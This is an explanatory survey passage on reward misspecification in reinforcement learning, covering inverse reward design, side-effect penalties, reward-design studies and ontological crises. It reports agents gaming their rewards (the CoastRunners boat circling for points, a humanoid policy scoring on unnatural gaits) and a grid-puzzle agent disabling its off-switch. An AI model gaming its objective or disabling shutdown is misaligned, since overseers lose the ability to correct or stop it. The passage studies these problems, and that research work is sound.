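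The theory of reward hacking leads to the same limit, since a non-trivial proxy is generally safe only if it ranks policies as the true reward does. Skalse and Abate prove that, for given dynamics, a reward ranks all policies this way only if it differs from the true reward by potential shaping, a change of scale, or a change that keeps the expected reward for each action in each state the same. If the owner of the cleaning robot forgot to reward cleaning the kitchen, none of these changes will add the missing reward. Adding it requires evidence about what the owner wanted, which a method such as inverse reward design tries to get from the stated reward.

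## How can an objective be written without knowing every possible strategy?

Designers usually test a reward function by thinking of a few things the agent might do and checking whether the good ones get more reward than the bad ones. Training then applies the same reward function to a huge number of behaviours nobody thought of.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

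Nothing in this account suggests a fault in the game's physics. Nearly everyone who plays a racing game tries to finish, so among human players a high score probably goes with finishing. An agent that pursued only the score got a high one without finishing. In the flawed warehouse simulator, by contrast, a reward for getting the box into the bay would have been good enough if the wall had been solid.

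### Changing the reward, the environment or the rules

A designer who has seen an unintended strategy can change the reward, change the environment or forbid the strategy outright. The choice depends on whether the strategy would work where the agent will operate, and on whether any amount of reward could justify it.

If a strategy works only because the simulator is wrong, the simulator needs to be fixed. Suppose a robot learns to throw boxes through a wall because the simulator's collision check is faulty. A penalty for boxes that pass through walls would stop the throwing, but the collision check would still be faulty, and the robot might learn to run through the wall itself.

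If the strategy would also work in reality and the designer dislikes the result, the problem is the reward. OpenAI could have rewarded its boat-racing agent for finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues imagine a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, so it hides things under tables. Rewarding the robot for putting things where they belong would help much more than changing the house.

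A constraint makes sense when the designer can name the unwanted action and no reward should justify it. The tokamak team removed the coils that strained its machine from the controller's available actions. A penalty only lowers the action's return, and how large it needs to be depends on the dynamics. In the flawed simulator, the throw returns 0.77 and the 20-step walk 0.36, so a penalty stops the throwing only if it lowers the throw's return by more than 0.41. If the walk took 40 steps, it would return 0.13, and the penalty would have to exceed 0.64. A designer who does not know how long the walk is cannot set the penalty, but can still forbid throwing. A drawback of the ban is that it also stops the robot from throwing a box through an open hatch.

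Designers sometimes combine these repairs, as OpenAI did when it enclosed the hide-and-seek arena and also penalised agents for leaving it. But each repair requires somebody to have seen or thought of the strategy.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to handle situations the designer never considered. Suppose an engineer tests a robot on grass and dirt and writes a reward that does not mention lava. A robot that takes the reward literally treats lava as harmless, when the more sensible inference is that the engineer was not thinking about lava.

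Their method treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour, by the designer's true standard, in the environment the designer had in mind:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β V)

Here w̃ is the written reward, w is a candidate for the intended one, and M is the environment the designer had in mind. V is the return, measured by w, of an agent that pursues w̃ in M. The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. If β is zero, the written reward carries no information. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate:

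P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β V) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(β V) over all the rewards the designer could have written. Dividing by it prevents a candidate from seeming likely just because it scores every behaviour highly.

An agent in an environment without lava never touches lava, so V is the same no matter what value the candidate reward assigns to lava. The written reward therefore doesn't change how uncertain the robot is about lava.

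The robot also needs a way to act on this uncertainty. Suppose that reaching the target earns 1 and each step subtracts 0.05. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while the detour takes eight steps and avoids it. Under the written reward, the direct route returns 0.8 and the detour returns 0.6. If the true reward for lava is equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1, the direct route still returns 0.8 on average, so a robot that maximises the average drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. In the worst case the direct route returns −0.2, so the robot takes the detour.

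"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of the test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise each type of ground. In a harder version, it received 50 numbers for each square, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and targets. The robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it could not identify lava. Both did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

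Worst-case planning makes the robot too cautious. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". Worst-case planning also does not help the robot choose between delivering to the relocated loading bay and delivering behind the wall, because either delivery earns nothing if the other place is the right one. The robot would have to ask, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be essential.

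The method also depends on knowing which environment the designer had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, lists what the robot must already know, including how an agent would behave under the written reward. In the flawed warehouse simulator, an agent given that reward throws boxes through walls. If the robot takes M to be the simulator as it really is, it will infer that the designer probably approves of this behavior. To reach the right conclusion, it would have to take M to be the simulator the designer believed in, with solid walls.

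Other researchers made the evidence easier to supply. With the method in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot combines these rewards as independent evidence about the true reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method that searches for environments in which a draft reward would fail. In one example it found, the draft reward made a self-driving car crash on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. A search for traffic that looks difficult would probably have missed this case. In tests with a simulated designer, the method did better than one that searched for difficult environments.

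### Penalties for side effects

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tried to prevent damage that the designer had not listed. Breaking a machine, for example, interferes with many possible goals, so an agent that keeps its ability to pursue other goals will probably leave intact the things its designer forgot to mention.

Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. The agent learns how much return it could get from each of them and pays a penalty whenever an action changes those amounts, compared with doing nothing:

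penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get from the ith extra reward after action a. The scale is the sum of these returns after doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the warehouse robot could push a crate into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. With three extra rewards, the returns are 5, 3 and 2 if the robot waits and 4, 1 and 2 if it pushes. They differ by 1, 2 and 0, so the penalty is 3. The scale is 10, so with λ at 0.67 the push lowers the robot's reward by about 0.2.

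The researchers tested this in five small grid puzzles. An ordinary Q-learning agent pushed a crate into a corner in one and bumped into a person in another. The full method avoided the side effects in all five puzzles, and as few as five random extra rewards could be enough.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. In a puzzle with such a switch, an agent that disables it can attain more than one that lets itself be shut down. The penalty also has to compare each action with doing nothing from that step onward. Agents that instead compared the world with one in which they had never acted rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

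The method is much weaker when the agent does not know the effects of its actions. If the robot has not learned that the crate will be stuck, pushing it does not change the robot's estimates, so the penalty is zero. In the puzzles, the agent learned these estimates through 4,000 episodes of random exploration, in which it was free to cause the damage it would later avoid. Exploring this way does no harm in a grid puzzle, but it could in a factory.

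Delayed effects are also a problem. In the off-switch puzzle, the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. With γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 under an extra reward for being on. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore 1 instead of 250, and the model-free version of the agent disabled it. The version that passed looked nine steps ahead, but it used a perfect model of the puzzle.

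Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the method scales to complex environments. The method still needs good estimates of what each action makes possible, and somebody has to choose λ. In the puzzles, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and removed every other possibility. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, so that mistakes are more likely to be overly cautious. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still describes the method with a fixed λ.

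### How experts write rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had written their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with training in the field, from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, write a reward function for a small grid puzzle in which the agent has to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns with a probability of 10 per cent at each step. Participants had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

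Of the participants, 53 per cent wrote a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the puzzle. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards worked, compared with 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. One participant's four reward values, which included 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither, worked under some dynamics but not others. With food three steps from the water, the agent has about a 73 per cent chance of reaching the food before thirst returns, and the best policy is to go and eat. With food nine steps away, the chance falls to 39 per cent, and the best policy is to stay by the water and go hungry.

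Most participants (83 per cent) had judged how good each state was by itself, and only 30 per cent remarked on how rewards add up over time. The results support the main assumption of inverse reward design, since most of the rewards worked in the easy layout. But its formula treats designers' errors as independent, and these experts tended to make the same mistake.

Participants in the study by Booth and colleagues also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 whose rewards the researchers could check, 15 submitted one that did much worse with at least one standard algorithm than a reward they had tried and abandoned. One person's final reward scored 1,031 with an algorithm called DDQN, while an earlier attempt scored 138,092. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned the task with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99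 and again with 0.8. The correlation between the rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. These results come from a single puzzle, but they show that good behaviour in training can depend as much on the algorithm as on the reward.

### Checking a reward without training an agent

A designer can find some errors by calculating the returns of a few imagined episodes by hand. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, drew up eight checks and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars. They examined ten of the papers closely, often with help from the original researchers. These are the checks that produced counts:

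| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, as well as good results? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers |
| Does staying parked earn more than crashing halfway? | Yes in 2 of 9 |
| Does staying parked earn more than driving with the crash rate of a drunk teenager? | Yes in 0 of 9 |
| Did the designers adjust the reward until the agent behaved well? | Yes in 8 of 8 |
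| Does the paper fully describe the reward, discount factor, time step and end of an episode? | Yes in 1 of 10 |

The other three checks look for loopholes that agents have learned, results that the reward leaves out, and results that it counts twice.

The comparison with a drunk teenager uses the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

G(parked) = p G(arrival) + (1 − p) G(crash)

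Suppose that a 10-kilometre trip earns 100, a crash halfway earns −50 and staying parked earns 0. Driving and parking then have the same expected reward when the car has a one in three chance of finishing the trip, so the reward favours driving as long as the car covers more than 10 kilometres per crash. Raising that threshold to 100,000 kilometres would require a crash penalty of about a million. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have favoured driving over staying parked at 2,000 times the estimated crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.

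Knox and colleagues accept that an agent facing such a penalty can learn never to move. To avoid this, they suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the agent improves. They also recommend keeping the true reward separate from any reward that only guides learning, and preferably using a safe kind of guiding reward, such as potential-based shaping.

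These checks require almost no knowledge of the dynamics, because the designer specifies what happens in each episode, but they find only errors that appear in episodes someone thinks of. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the idea into a score for how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of episodes, and warns that the score is unreliable if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes.

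### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do the trial and error. A model writes a reward function as code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code after seeing the results. Language models can make the same mistakes as human designers. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports a generated reward that gave an agent 0.02 for every step forward in a puzzle about a locked door. The agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle about 5 per cent of the time. An automatic check detected the combination of high reward and low success and sent this information to the language model. A designer could run such a check only with a measure of success separate from the reward.

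That measure can be wrong too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods, and two of its authors rated videos of the resulting behaviour. On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned at least 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much, so the benchmark's reward was at fault, not only the training.

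An odd gait may be harmless, and the raters often disagreed about what counts as natural. A more worrying policy scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video. The raters' judgements of whether a task was complete correlated with the benchmark at 0.78 on simple robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on patient-care tasks. A person or model judging such tasks needs the force readings as well as the video.

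### Asking about behaviour before it happens

People can also judge imagined behaviour before a robot does anything dangerous. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method for environments whose dynamics, reward and unsafe states are all unknown at the start. The method first learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour, then generates imagined episodes. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the method trains several networks to predict the labels.

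The method chooses four kinds of episode: those on which the networks disagree most, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like earlier ones. The episodes with the highest predicted reward are the most useful against unintended strategies, because they show the person what an agent would try to do if it trained on the current reward. Each invented episode τ maximises

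J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures one of these four qualities and p(τ) is the probability of the episode according to the learned model. A high λ keeps the episodes realistic.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It trained far from the trap but started close to it in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two methods that used labels only for behaviour in the training environment did not learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. The labels came from a program that knew the true reward, so the experiment did not measure the effect of human error.

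The success also depended on setting λ to zero, which let the method generate queries about positions that the agent could not have reached in a realistic episode. In a car-racing game, however, fully realistic episodes worked best. A designer who does not know how the new environment will differ from the old one cannot easily tell which value of λ to use.

The learned model also needs data. Reddy and colleagues collected theirs with random actions, which could be unsafe on a real machine, so they suggest using recordings of careful human behaviour instead. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later reported about a tenth of the unsafe behaviour that reinforcement learning typically requires, and noted that some tasks would need more accurate models. Labelling events as good or bad does not make a model more accurate. That would require asking whether the model's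 predictions are realistic, as in RENEW.

### When the agent replaces its model

Even a well-chosen objective has to refer to something, such as the position of a box. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) asked what happens to an objective defined in terms of an agent's model when the agent replaces that model. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, where its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms. A warehouse robot would face a similar problem if its designer defined the reward by box coordinates and later gave the robot a world model that represents video as unlabelled numbers.

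One option is to define the objective in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the signal is only a proxy for what the designer wants, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

He proposes translating the objective. For models with finitely many states, he looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over the old states, and a second map in the other direction. A computer adjusts both maps until each model can predict, as nearly as possible, what the other predicts about the results of actions and about what the agent will observe. If U is the old objective, the value of a new state s′ is

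U′(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) U(s)

with the sum running over the old states s.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map matches each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and divides the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The translated objective gives 1 for the right-hand end and 0 for every other square, as one would hope.

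The end squares are easy to match between the two models because the agent can see them. Suppose the objective had been to stand on the third of the four squares. De Blanc's map would give the fourth of the five squares a value of 1 and the third about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is right if the designer meant "one step from the right-hand end" and wrong if the designer meant "two steps from the left". Both descriptions referred to the same square in the old model, and comparing the models' predictions cannot show which one the designer meant.

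De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also reached different solutions from different starting points, and the map above was the best of ten attempts. He presented it to invite others to work on the problem.
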